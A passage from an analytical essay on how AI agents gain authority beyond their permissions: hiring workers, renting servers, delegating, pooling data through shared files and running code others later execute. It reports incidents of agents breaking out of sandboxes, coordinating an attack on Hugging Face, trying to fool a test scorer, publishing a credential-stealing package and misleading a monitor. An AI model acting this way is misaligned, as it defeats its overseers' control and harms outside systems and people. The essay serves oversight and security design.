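| Agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

With the agent included, there are twenty combinations. Krook counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. These totals require counting the two entries marked "unlikely" as conditional and the one marked "very unlikely" as no liability.

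The tally makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine cases without liability are the agent itself, and the law doesn't convict tools. One guilty party is also enough for a conviction, so the gap matters only in rows that can have no guilty party. The second row always has one, because the user is guilty. The others can have none if the workers know nothing and, in the last two, the users intended no crime. In the invoice plan, if a stranger's mail prompted the agent's fraud, the stranger is the human planner and the old doctrine applies, provided that the police can find them. If the agent devised the fraud while pursuing a lawful task, the case falls in the first row and there may be nobody to convict.

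Krook would fill the gap partly with strict liability, which applies whatever the person intended. It would cover users and workers where the danger is common knowledge, and developers whose systems create risks to society at large. He would also make it an offence to bypass a model's safeguards knowingly. It makes sense to hold developers and users liable for their agents, since they can choose the safeguards and the budget. Extending liability to workers is harder to defend, because the courier who earned 25 dollars for delivering a letter could not have discovered the plan by being careful. Krook himself notes that when nobody can find the user, the police would have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible, as the only person they can identify.

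He rejects punishing the agent, because someone can start another copy under a new account. He raises the same objection to giving each agent an identifier, but sees more promise in tying every agent's actions to a human whose identity is known.

The paper has received few direct replies. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* summarises it favourably, and RentAHuman had not answered the site's request for comment. On the civil side, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that no contract or labour law fits a hiring party that is not a legal person. RentAHuman's terms partly address this by making the client responsible for the agent's actions and for paying the people it hires, according to Clubic. Such terms can settle who owes the courier 25 dollars, but they don't create the criminal intent missing from the first row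 of the table.

### Renting servers, phone numbers and accounts

When the agent hires a courier, it gains authority over what the courier does but no new permission, whereas renting a service gives it permissions of its own. A rented server will run any code the agent puts on it, outside the company's logs and controls. As long as somebody pays for the server, it will keep running even after the company shuts the agent down. A phone number lets the agent receive the codes that other services send to confirm a new account, and at least one agent has looked for money to buy a number. An account gives the agent a name under which it can publish, trade or hold funds.

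When an agent rents a server, the purchase resembles the create rule in the take-grant model, except that the new object is outside the company's access matrix. If an administrator later withdraws every right the company granted, the rented server will be unaffected.

Many providers require a payment card, a working phone number or a solved CAPTCHA. Banks and currency exchanges must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". An agent has no passport, so identity checks stop it from opening many accounts by itself. Payment checks stop much less, because the agent can use the company's genuine card.

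An identity check can confirm that a real person was present when the account opened. It can't easily reveal who will use the account afterwards. Among the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected were several that offered to pay people for getting through such checks:

| What the listing asked for | Pay offered per worker |
|---|---|
| Register with a cryptocurrency exchange and pass its identity check | $3–5 |
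| Open an email account and register it with an online phone service | $12–15 |
| Help with one-time login codes | $60 |
| Open a verified account on a financial platform | $150 |

The first two are well within a limit of 50 dollars per job. The email listings offered up to 100 places, and one of them drew 87 applications. These are only offers and applications, so the study cannot show how many accounts changed hands. Humans using the website posted at least some of the listings. The overall count of abuse is also rough. The paper's six categories contain 35 listings, while its test of screening rules counts 51. One listing that the coders marked as a security concern asked someone to bring a man in Barcelona a cold soft drink.

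Marketplaces could refuse the crudest of these jobs. Seven simple rules, which look for signs such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app, caught all 51 with one false alarm. Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on the same listings they used to develop them, and they expect a careful poster to evade the rules by rewording the request. RentAHuman has since begun to handle disputes by hand and to offer paid verification against scams, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, which relays WIRED's reporting. Clients often ask workers for proof of identity too, as YeckehZaare found in 30.9% of listings. Checks on clients would do more to limit an agent, and they would have to establish who is behind the account as well as whether the card works.

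The company can also restrict whom its agent can pay. An agent that may pay only a named courier firm cannot rent a server or post a job, which makes its spending power closer to an ordinary permission. The approved sellers must each offer a narrow range of goods or services, however, because a marketplace counts as one payee whatever its users sell. All four jobs in the invoice plan would appear on the company's statement as payments to the same approved site.

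Approving each purchase, with its payee, amount and purpose, would close that gap, much as AgentCap issues a token for each call. But someone would then have to judge every errand, which the company gave the agent a budget to avoid. The approver would also be relying on the agent's own description of each job, and an accurate description, such as "deliver a letter to reception", may not reveal a problem.

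## Working through other agents

The company's agent can also get help from other AI agents, which are available at any hour and don't need to be paid. It can delegate by starting or calling another agent and giving it a task, usually with stated rights for doing it. It can also influence another agent by writing something that changes what that agent does, without passing it any rights. A company can log every right that its agents delegate, but that log won't show influence, which can combine permissions that the company deliberately split between agents.

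### Delegation chains

Suppose the agent has too many invoices and passes some to a helper agent. If it shares its own login, the helper can do everything it can, and so can any agent the helper calls. Attenuation avoids this by making each agent pass on less authority than it holds.

In AgentCap, a token derived from another keeps the same action and resource, and its other limits can't be looser, so no token in a chain can allow more than the first. The number of further delegations allowed falls at every step, which limits the length of the chain. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have the gateway check every link back to the original token before it allows a call, so revoking the original disables all the tokens derived from it.

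The rule compares each helper only with the agent above it. An agent with a budget of five calls could give five to each of three helpers, who would then have fifteen between them unless the gateway also counted their calls against the parent's budget. The rule also requires the resource to stay the same, so an agent with a token for a whole folder cannot use the rule to give a helper access to just one file.

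### Agents with their own credentials

Attenuation limits a helper only if the helper acts with the rights it was given, and many agents have their own credentials. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes agents that answer questions about a database. Many of these agents connect through one shared account, which can read far more than most users are allowed to. In one example, a user asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table. The agent reads a restricted table of taxpayers' personal details and returns records that the user's own account could not have read.

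The data agent is a confused deputy, because a plain request can get it to use its own access for someone who lacks that access. If the request comes from another agent, that agent's tokens make no difference. The company could limit its invoice agent to a single read-only token that it cannot pass on, but if the invoice agent may also send questions to the data agent, the invoice agent's effective authority includes whatever the data agent will look up. To prevent this, every agent in the chain would have to pass on the identity of the person it is working for, and the database would have to check that person's rights.

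Agents from different makers increasingly communicate through shared protocols. MCP, the standard that RentAHuman uses, links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another without knowing its inner workings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed the evidence on both up to August 2026 and concluded that they help systems work together but "do not establish trustworthy delegation". A specification can define the messages and the security requirements, but, as Zhu and Cai point out, it is not evidence that a given implementation complies or that the agent at the other end is competent.

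A caller may therefore follow the protocol correctly and still not know whose credentials the called agent will use. AgentCap enforces its limits with a policy engine and a gateway that the company has to add around MCP. It treats messages between agents as carrying no authority, because an agent that receives one can use only its own tokens. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, a message carries no permission, but its sender gains authority whenever the receiver acts on it.

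### Two agents and a notes file

Suppose the company has two more agents. The records agent reads confidential customer files and prepares summaries for staff, but cannot send anything outside the company. The mail agent writes to suppliers and cannot open the customer files. Both use a shared notes file, where agents leave information that others may need.

| | Customer files | Notes file | Outside mail |
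|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | read | read, write | |
| Mail agent | | read, write | write |

The records agent notes that a large customer is close to bankruptcy and will probably cancel its spring order. A supplier then asks the mail agent why the company has reduced its order from them. The mail agent finds the note and gives the reason. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, and nobody asked either to leak anything.

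Bishop and Snyder's rules predict this. The mail agent reads a file that the records agent writes to, so by the post rule it can read from the records agent. The records agent reads the customer files, so by the spy rule the mail agent can read them too. The mail agent can also write to anyone outside. An administrator who checks the table one row at a time will find no agent with permission to both read the files and send mail.

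AgentCap's policy analyser reports any policy that allows both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside, and a policy can forbid this combination. However, the ban applies only to rights held in the same session, so it would miss two agents that run in separate sessions and share a file.

Pooling can also happen across several requests to one agent. *Data Agents Under Attack* describes a data agent that answers two queries its policies allow, and the difference between the answers reveals one taxpayer's exact figure. For example, one query could return a total for twelve people and the other a total for eleven of them.

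Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested what happens when a safeguard checks each agent's contribution separately. They split a protected record among several agents so that no piece identified it. For example, one agent might hold the digits 12 and another 34, which a third joins into the access code 1234. The last agent then proposed sending the complete record somewhere that the policy forbade. The safeguard let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions when it checked each piece alone, and none when it checked the pieces together. Both versions completed the same 459 of 480 permitted actions.

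Zhang and colleagues constructed the pieces to pass the separate check, so the 86% figure measures how badly that check can fail, not how often agents leak records. When models wrote the messages and notes themselves, the pieces were joined into the forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases, each time by the same model.

Checking everything together also gets harder as teams grow. In another test, agents split a record as widely as the team allowed. In 19 of 168 cases, the checker had all the information but could not connect the pieces to the protected record, and the safeguard let the action proceed. Blocking everything it failed to identify would also have stopped some of the work the team was meant to do.

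### Counting conspirators

Bishop and Snyder suggested counting how many subjects would have to cooperate in a transfer. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, worked out the exact minimum for transfers of rights, and used "conspiracy" to mean the number of subjects who have to act.

His method gives each subject an access set, which contains the subject and everything it can take rights from or grant rights to without anyone else's help. A right can pass along a path if the acting subjects' access sets cover the path and overlap, so that one subject can leave the right where the next can collect it. Sometimes a subject in the middle also has to act, because its neighbours on both sides can only grant to it, or can only take from it. If the smallest cover has $k$ access sets and there are $\ell$ of these middle subjects, the minimum conspiracy has $k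 + \ell$ subjects.

Suppose one agent (the requester) wants a right that another (the owner) holds, and in some cases a third agent stands between them.

| Arrows in the graph | Who has to act | Minimum conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| The requester has the take right over the owner | Requester | 1 |
| The requester has the take right over the go-between, and the owner has the grant right over it | Requester and owner | 2 |
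| The requester and the owner both have the grant right over the go-between | All three | 3 |

In the second row, the go-between doesn't need to do anything, because the owner gives it the right and the requester takes the right from it. In the third row, the requester can't take anything, so the go-between has to hand the right over.

Snyder also defines theft, in which a subject gains a right that no original owner granted to anyone. Theft is possible only in the first row. An owner can still contribute in other ways, because others might trick it into helping. A conspiracy in his sense therefore requires only subjects whose separate actions together transfer the right, not agreement or bad intent.

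The records agent never hands over its right to read the files, so Snyder's count doesn't cover the notes file. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) extended the count to information and used it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft on a network. Two of the company's agents have to act before information about the customer's troubles reaches the supplier.

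That number is much less reassuring for agents whose normal work is to write notes and use them than it might be for people who knew the rules. A thief would have to persuade two such people separately, but copies of one model are likely to respond to the same message in the same way, so an argument that works on one may work on hundreds.

### The Hugging Face incident

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, among agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they could all install software packages from the same internal store, Artifactory, which didn't keep its users' activity separate.

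Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main message board began on 8 July with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It found that it could create directories in the package store, and gave one a name asking for help. Other agents saw the name and replied in the same way. They needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to do this.

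Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

In Bishop and Snyder's graph, the store is an object that every agent can read and write, so the post rule connects every agent with every other. With 1,200 agents, this one store connects 719,400 pairs. An analysis of the arrangement alone would have found these pairs if it had included the agents' ability to write to the store. OpenAI had set up the store as a place to get software from.

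In the attack itself, the agents used other people's credentials and exploited security flaws, which no permission covered. The board is the better example of how much coordination can arise from harmless-looking permissions.

No agent on the board had the right to direct the others, but within days they were dividing up the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. (Similarly, agents that tried to place malicious code in an open-source project that month left accounts for later agents to use.) The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

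The agents also invented rules for managing what they shared. They could post HOLD or VETO to stop an action, and some files had a single owner, the only agent allowed to change them. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then did the owner's job, for which the owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

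Some of this was persuasion that an agent might also try on Bob. The board's projects needed agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. When one agent that had promised to take part asked for a delay, another told it that the result would save hundreds and that it should honour its commitment. The first agent agreed, although it wrote in its reasoning that its gut said not to throw away its remaining budget.

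Orders seem to have mattered less than shared information. METR had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 cited an interest in the scorer, 25 an assignment or division of labour, and 21 a wish to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Many wrote that it was outside their task. METR found one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset, and the agents dropped the idea on ethical grounds.

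### Whether instructions and errors spread

The incident offers better evidence of how errors spread than any experiment here. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks at once. Many had got the idea that there was a check from the paper describing the test. Newcomers then read it as fact on the board, and hundreds of agents worked on getting past the check.

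The agents corrected some other mistakes. One agent wrongly predicted when the sandboxes would next reset, and others soon pointed out the error. A later prediction persuaded several agents to hurry their plans, but the reset didn't come. The agents could check these predictions by waiting, but no agent could see how the scorer worked until it had submitted its answer, which ended its run.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with shared memory, through which outdated or corrupted information can pass from one agent or user to another. Checking each agent separately therefore isn't enough.

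Zhang and colleagues put false claims about what was authorised into the material that agents shared, and varied the real policy independently. The system's actions followed the real policy. The effect of the false claims stayed within ten percentage points in either direction, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. This is encouraging, but their system had a trusted policy to consult. Agents without one can do much worse. In a study by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a messaging agent treated an instruction planted in a database as its user's request.

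The agents on the Artifactory board had no trusted source on what other agents were entitled to ask. Their training may have made them more willing to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and according to its technical report on the incident, some also learned to improvise channels when the tool was switched off. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

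These agents also worked without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. A company whose agents have achievable work and closer supervision should expect much less of this behaviour. One weakness of the investigation is that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. The investigators noticed no deliberate distortion by the model but could not rule it out.

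OpenAI had already removed one such board by accident. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory files, using shared credentials that OpenAI had issued for installing software. In early July, after agents took over the store and caused an outage, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy, withdrew the shared credentials from new runs and restricted agents' requests. This erased the notes, but the leaders of the response had not realised how significant the board was. Two days later, agents were posting again, this time in directory names.

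## Writing code and documents that others later run

OpenAI's agents left one another messages in the directory names of a package store, but the store existed to distribute software. A message has an effect only if its reader decides to act on it, whereas a computer that installs and runs software carries out whatever instructions the author put in it.

When a program executes a file of instructions, the instructions run with the rights of whoever started the program. In deferred execution, someone else's computer runs the file after the author writes it, often much later and in a place the author cannot reach. An agent that may write a file but not run it can therefore still cause anything the file's eventual user has the right to do.

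Bishop and Snyder's rules treat Bob and the build server alike, because each reads something the agent can write. But the arrangement-only bound is a much better estimate for the build server. Bob can refuse to pay, whatever the email says, while the build server runs any code on the main branch. A few merged lines can therefore make it do anything its rights allow.

Withdrawing the agent's permissions doesn't stop the code it has already written from running. If an administrator shuts the agent down on Friday, the code a reviewer merged on Thursday will still run on Monday. The logs will show the build server using its own permissions to update the live servers, and somebody will have to search the project's history to find out that the agent wrote the code.

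### Pull requests, packages and spreadsheets

In most software projects, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, which shows the new code beside the old. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes, then merges or closes it. The company's agent proposes its changes this way, and the reviewer acts as the maintainer.

A pull request can also change the build scripts, which contain the commands the build server runs to assemble the software. Those commands run before any customer installs a release. Many projects also test each proposed change automatically, so the code runs before anyone has read it. The company's matrix would need another row for the machine that runs these tests. Careful projects give that machine very few rights.

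A package registry is a public store from which programmers install other people's code. The main ones are PyPI for Python, RubyGems for Ruby and npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can open an account and publish. Packages usually depend on other packages, so a developer who installs one also runs code by people they have never heard of. Some packages run code during installation.

In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware spread through software projects. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, relaying a security group's quarterly review, reports that the first wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads in total and reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, apparently about the same episode, acknowledges that the attack affected the keys OpenAI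 uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. A signature assures a user's device that an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone holding those keys could have passed off their own program as OpenAI's. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, and replaced the certificates.

The malware also used configuration files for AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. These assistants load certain files whenever they start work on a project. Some contain settings, which may include commands that run automatically. Others contain plain-English instructions, such as a request to run the tests after every change, or notes that an agent has saved for later sessions (a memory file). A language model has no firm division between documents and programs, because any sentence it reads can influence what it does next. An agent that can edit one of these files may therefore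 change how it and other agents behave when they later open the project. A prompt injection saved in such a file can last for months instead of ending with the session.

Ordinary office files can contain instructions too. Suppose the agent sends Bob a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices with a formula that looks up figures in another workbook, which Bob has permission to open but the agent doesn't. The spreadsheet program calculates the formula on Bob's computer. If Bob lets the program update its links, saves the file and mails it back, the agent receives those figures. This can happen even if the agent only wanted the total to be right. Spreadsheet programs usually warn users before fetching outside data, so the result depends partly on whether Bob reads the warning.

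### A malicious package on PyPI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was most concerned about a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve secret information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the model soon found credentials that let it use the connection.

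A document in the exercise mentioned that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a particular Python package, but PyPI had no package of that name. The model planned to publish one that would collect credentials from any computer that installed it, and then wait. It spent most of the session trying to get an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published three versions. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and credentials leaked from one of them gave the model access to a security vendor's live database.

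| Step | Permission the model used | Authority it gained |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the exercise | Credentials from the exercise and the open connection | Contact with public websites |
| It registers on PyPI | The public's right to open an account | The account's right to publish |
| It publishes the package | The account's right to publish | Running code on any computer that installs the package |
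| Fifteen systems install the package | None; the code uses each system's rights | Whatever each system lets an installed package do |
| One system leaks its credentials | None | A working login to the vendor's services |
| It uses the login | The vendor's own credentials | Access to the vendor's live database |

The model had no permission on any of the 15 systems, but it had authority over them because their owners routinely installed new packages. The leak then turned that authority into permission, as Bob would by mailing the agent his payment password.

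The user the model was waiting for did not exist. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, whose scanners install new packages in isolated environments to check whether they are harmful. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how many ordinary developers would have installed it. People who run such scanners expect malicious code, yet one of them had left the credentials for a live database where the package could access them.

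Anthropic was assessing its own model, and it has arranged for METR to investigate independently. Anthropic points out that the model ran without the safeguards in its public products, and that in ordinary use nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later decided that this was too generous, partly because replays of the transcript suggested that the model had explained away signs that the internet was real.

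### The RubyGems claim

On 11 May 2026, new accounts began appearing on RubyGems every two or three minutes and publishing junk packages. RubyGems suspended registration for four days and removed more than 500 files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. Nobody publicly identified the source until 11 September, when Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, published a report attributing the packages to agents inside OpenAI.

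Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* describes the group's evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, though anyone could have typed that. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files, by the same methods, as agents that had earlier taken over a German wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing evidence.

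OpenAI then confirmed the central claim, saying that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Several other claims remain unresolved.

| Claim | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents used RubyGems in May | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Their packages ran code on another site's servers | Reported by Nightingale; OpenAI's short statement doesn't address it |
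| They tried to steal other users' keys through an unknown flaw | Reported by Nightingale; OpenAI could not verify it |
| They succeeded in stealing keys | No evidence that they did, though nobody has ruled it out |

The third and fourth rows matter most for anyone who installs Ruby packages. Digital Trends' *OpenAI AI agents were linked to a cyberattack on RubyGems* says that the flaws could have let the agents publish altered versions of other people's packages. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) reports no sign of malicious use in the access logs, but these cover only a recent period.

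The number of packages is also uncertain. Estimates range from hundreds to tens of thousands, and nobody has reconciled them, according to Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026). TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* mistakenly attributes the September report to RubyGems. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, which runs the registry, said he did not know who was responsible.

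If Nightingale's account is right, the agents used deferred execution to get round a missing permission. OpenAI had asked them to fill in spreadsheets and write reports in an environment without full internet access. They had no permission to browse the web, but they could publish packages on RubyGems, and a separate site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for packages there. Building it ran the agents' code on RubyDoc's servers, which were permitted to browse the web and fetched public documents from British local councils. New packages then carried the documents back to RubyGems.

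This is also why "supply-chain attack" describes the episode poorly. The security company Socket observed in May that the packages did not seem designed to compromise large numbers of developers, according to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026). The harm fell mostly on the people running the registry and on new users who couldn't sign up. Nightingale understands that OpenAI had never told RubyGems who was responsible. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' past activity and has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

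### How much code people still review

An agent can publish a package on a registry without anyone's agreement, but the company's agent needs the reviewer to merge its code. That requirement can offer protection only if a person actually looks at the change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of a company with a "2x mandate", which required its developers to double their output. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 number, but reviewers to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%.

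Suppose the company had started with 100 pull requests a month and ten reviewers, who looked at 89 of them. At the study's growth rates, it would now have 310 pull requests a month and 15 reviewers, who would look at about 211. Each reviewer would handle about 14 pull requests a month instead of nine, and about 99 would be merged or closed with no human review, up from 11.

Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI-written changes as with others. After the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They also drew about 9% more human comments, though this result was less stable. They were larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41 for other changes. Developers merged both kinds at the same rate.

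The company kept up by relying less on its human reviewers. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. An AI reviewer can read every change, but it may miss the same faults as an AI author, especially if both are copies of one model. It may also be open to persuasion. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, one that looked for sabotage in a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI case, because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

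Public projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories, most of them from prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces throughout the period, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific contributors may be responsible for it. Among those whom the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

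*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects. Most closed without any explicit review, and developers with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

All these figures measure whether somebody looked at a change, not whether that person would have caught a harmful one. The two can differ a lot, as they did for most testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission requests.

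### What reading the source can miss

A reviewer who understands every line of source code still hasn't seen the compiled program that runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that this program can differ from its source code without any trace of the difference in the source.

Thompson's example was the compiler for the C language, which is itself written in C and therefore compiles new versions of itself. His trick had four steps:

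1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it would add a back door.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted that, so he added a second rule. When the compiler recognised its own source, it would put both rules into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source once and installed the result.
4. He removed both rules from the source.

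The source of `login` had always been clean, and the compiler's source was clean again. But the installed compiler still contained both rules, and rebuilding it from the clean source would produce another compiler with the same rules. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code, and that the same trick could work in an assembler or in hardware.

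David A. Wheeler later described a countermeasure in his doctoral dissertation. A checker compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, its own output from that source should match the checker's final output bit for bit. This works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick and if compiling the same source always gives the same output, which many build processes don't guarantee.

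The build server may download packages that the company's reviewer never sees, and a release may include files that are not in the repository, as happened with the xz Utils backdoor of 2024. An agent that can only propose changes to the source would need the reviewer to approve a change to the build process before it could use either route. But companies also ask coding agents to maintain build servers, and an agent with that job can change what customers run without opening a pull request.

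## The xz Utils backdoor of 2024

An attack on xz Utils, a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, relied on the gap between the project's source code and its releases. The attacker worked on the project under the name "Jia Tan" from October 2021 to March 2024. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was, as FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) notes, or even whether it was one person. No evidence has emerged that an AI took part, and the campaign began more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The attack is relevant here as a precedent for the method, because Jia Tan began with the right anyone has to email a public mailing list and came close to being able to run commands on servers around the world.

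### From a compression library to a login server

xz Utils includes liblzma, a library, which is code that other programs load and use. Lasse Collin, who maintained it, described the work as an unpaid hobby. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu used xz Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Debian and Ubuntu are Linux distributions, complete systems that their makers assemble from thousands of separate projects.

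Administrators log in to remote Linux servers through OpenSSH, whose server program, sshd, checks each user's key or password. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modified sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified sshd loaded a systemd library, which loaded liblzma. A library runs inside the program that loads it, with that program's rights, so anyone who could change liblzma could change how sshd checked a login.

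The OpenSSH developers had not chosen this connection. It did not exist on Arch Linux, Gentoo or NixOS, which left sshd unmodified. Someone working out who had authority over Debian's login servers would have had to trace the path from sshd through systemd to a hobby compression project.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from mailing-list posts and the project's records. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the list a first patch, which proposed adding a settings file for text editors. Other harmless patches followed, and in February 2022 Collin merged one credited to Jia Tan's email address.

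In April, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest but that long-term mental health issues had limited his "ability to care". Two weeks later, someone called Dennis Ens expressed sympathy and asked Collin why he didn't hand over part of the project. Many of the email addresses used in this campaign appear nowhere else, even in leaked data, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found no direct link between the accounts.

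It is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved. On 19 May, 19 days before Kumar called for a new maintainer, Collin had already written that Jia Tan might have a bigger role because his own resources were too limited. Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and doing the work well. The emails may have mostly moved someone who already agreed, as the petition conversations did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

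Jia Tan was merging changes without Collin by 30 December 2022, and on 18 March 2023 published a release for the first time, version 5.4.2. Cox says that Jia Tan joined the project's new GitHub organisation in October 2022, while Przymus and Durieux say that Jia Tan created it in December and so owned it. But Collin was entitled to share control of his project, and he did so openly, changing its documentation to name both maintainers.

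Collin (2024) states in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan had access only to what was hosted on GitHub, and never to the main website or Collin's own code server. This limit was sensible by the standard of least permission, but it made no difference because the attack needed only the right to change the code and publish releases.

### What the release did

In June 2023, an account called Hans Jansen contributed a feature that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a function when a program started. Collin accepted it. The feature may have been innocent, but it gave the backdoor a way to run early. Jia Tan had earlier arranged to receive bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source code, and in July switched the new feature off in those tests.

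On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added files containing a hidden program to the project's test data. Compression libraries are tested on damaged and odd-looking files, which nobody expects to be able to read. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day as a tarball, an archive that distributions download and build. The tarball included an altered build script that was not in the repository.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that disclosed the attack, and the later analysis by Przymus and Durieux describe what happened when a distribution used it:

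1. The script checked that it was running in a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the format Fedora uses) on the common x86-64 type of processor. If not, it did nothing.
2. It extracted the hidden program from the test files and built it into liblzma.
3. When sshd started and loaded liblzma, the feature from 2023 caused the hidden code to run before the system locked the table of addresses where sshd finds its functions.
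4. The hidden code changed one address, so that sshd called the attacker's code when it checked a certain type of key.
5. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

NVD's *CVE-2024-3094*, the US government's database entry for the flaw, confirms that the build extracted a ready-made program from a disguised test file. The table shows what Jia Tan was permitted to do at each stage.

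| Stage | Permission held | Who gave it | Authority reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Email patches to the list | Open to anyone | Changes that Collin read and accepted |
| December 2022 | Change the repository | Collin | Changes that nobody else had approved |
| March 2023 | Build and publish releases | Collin | Code in the packages that distributions built |
| February 2024 | None in Debian or Fedora | Nobody | Code on machines running their test versions |
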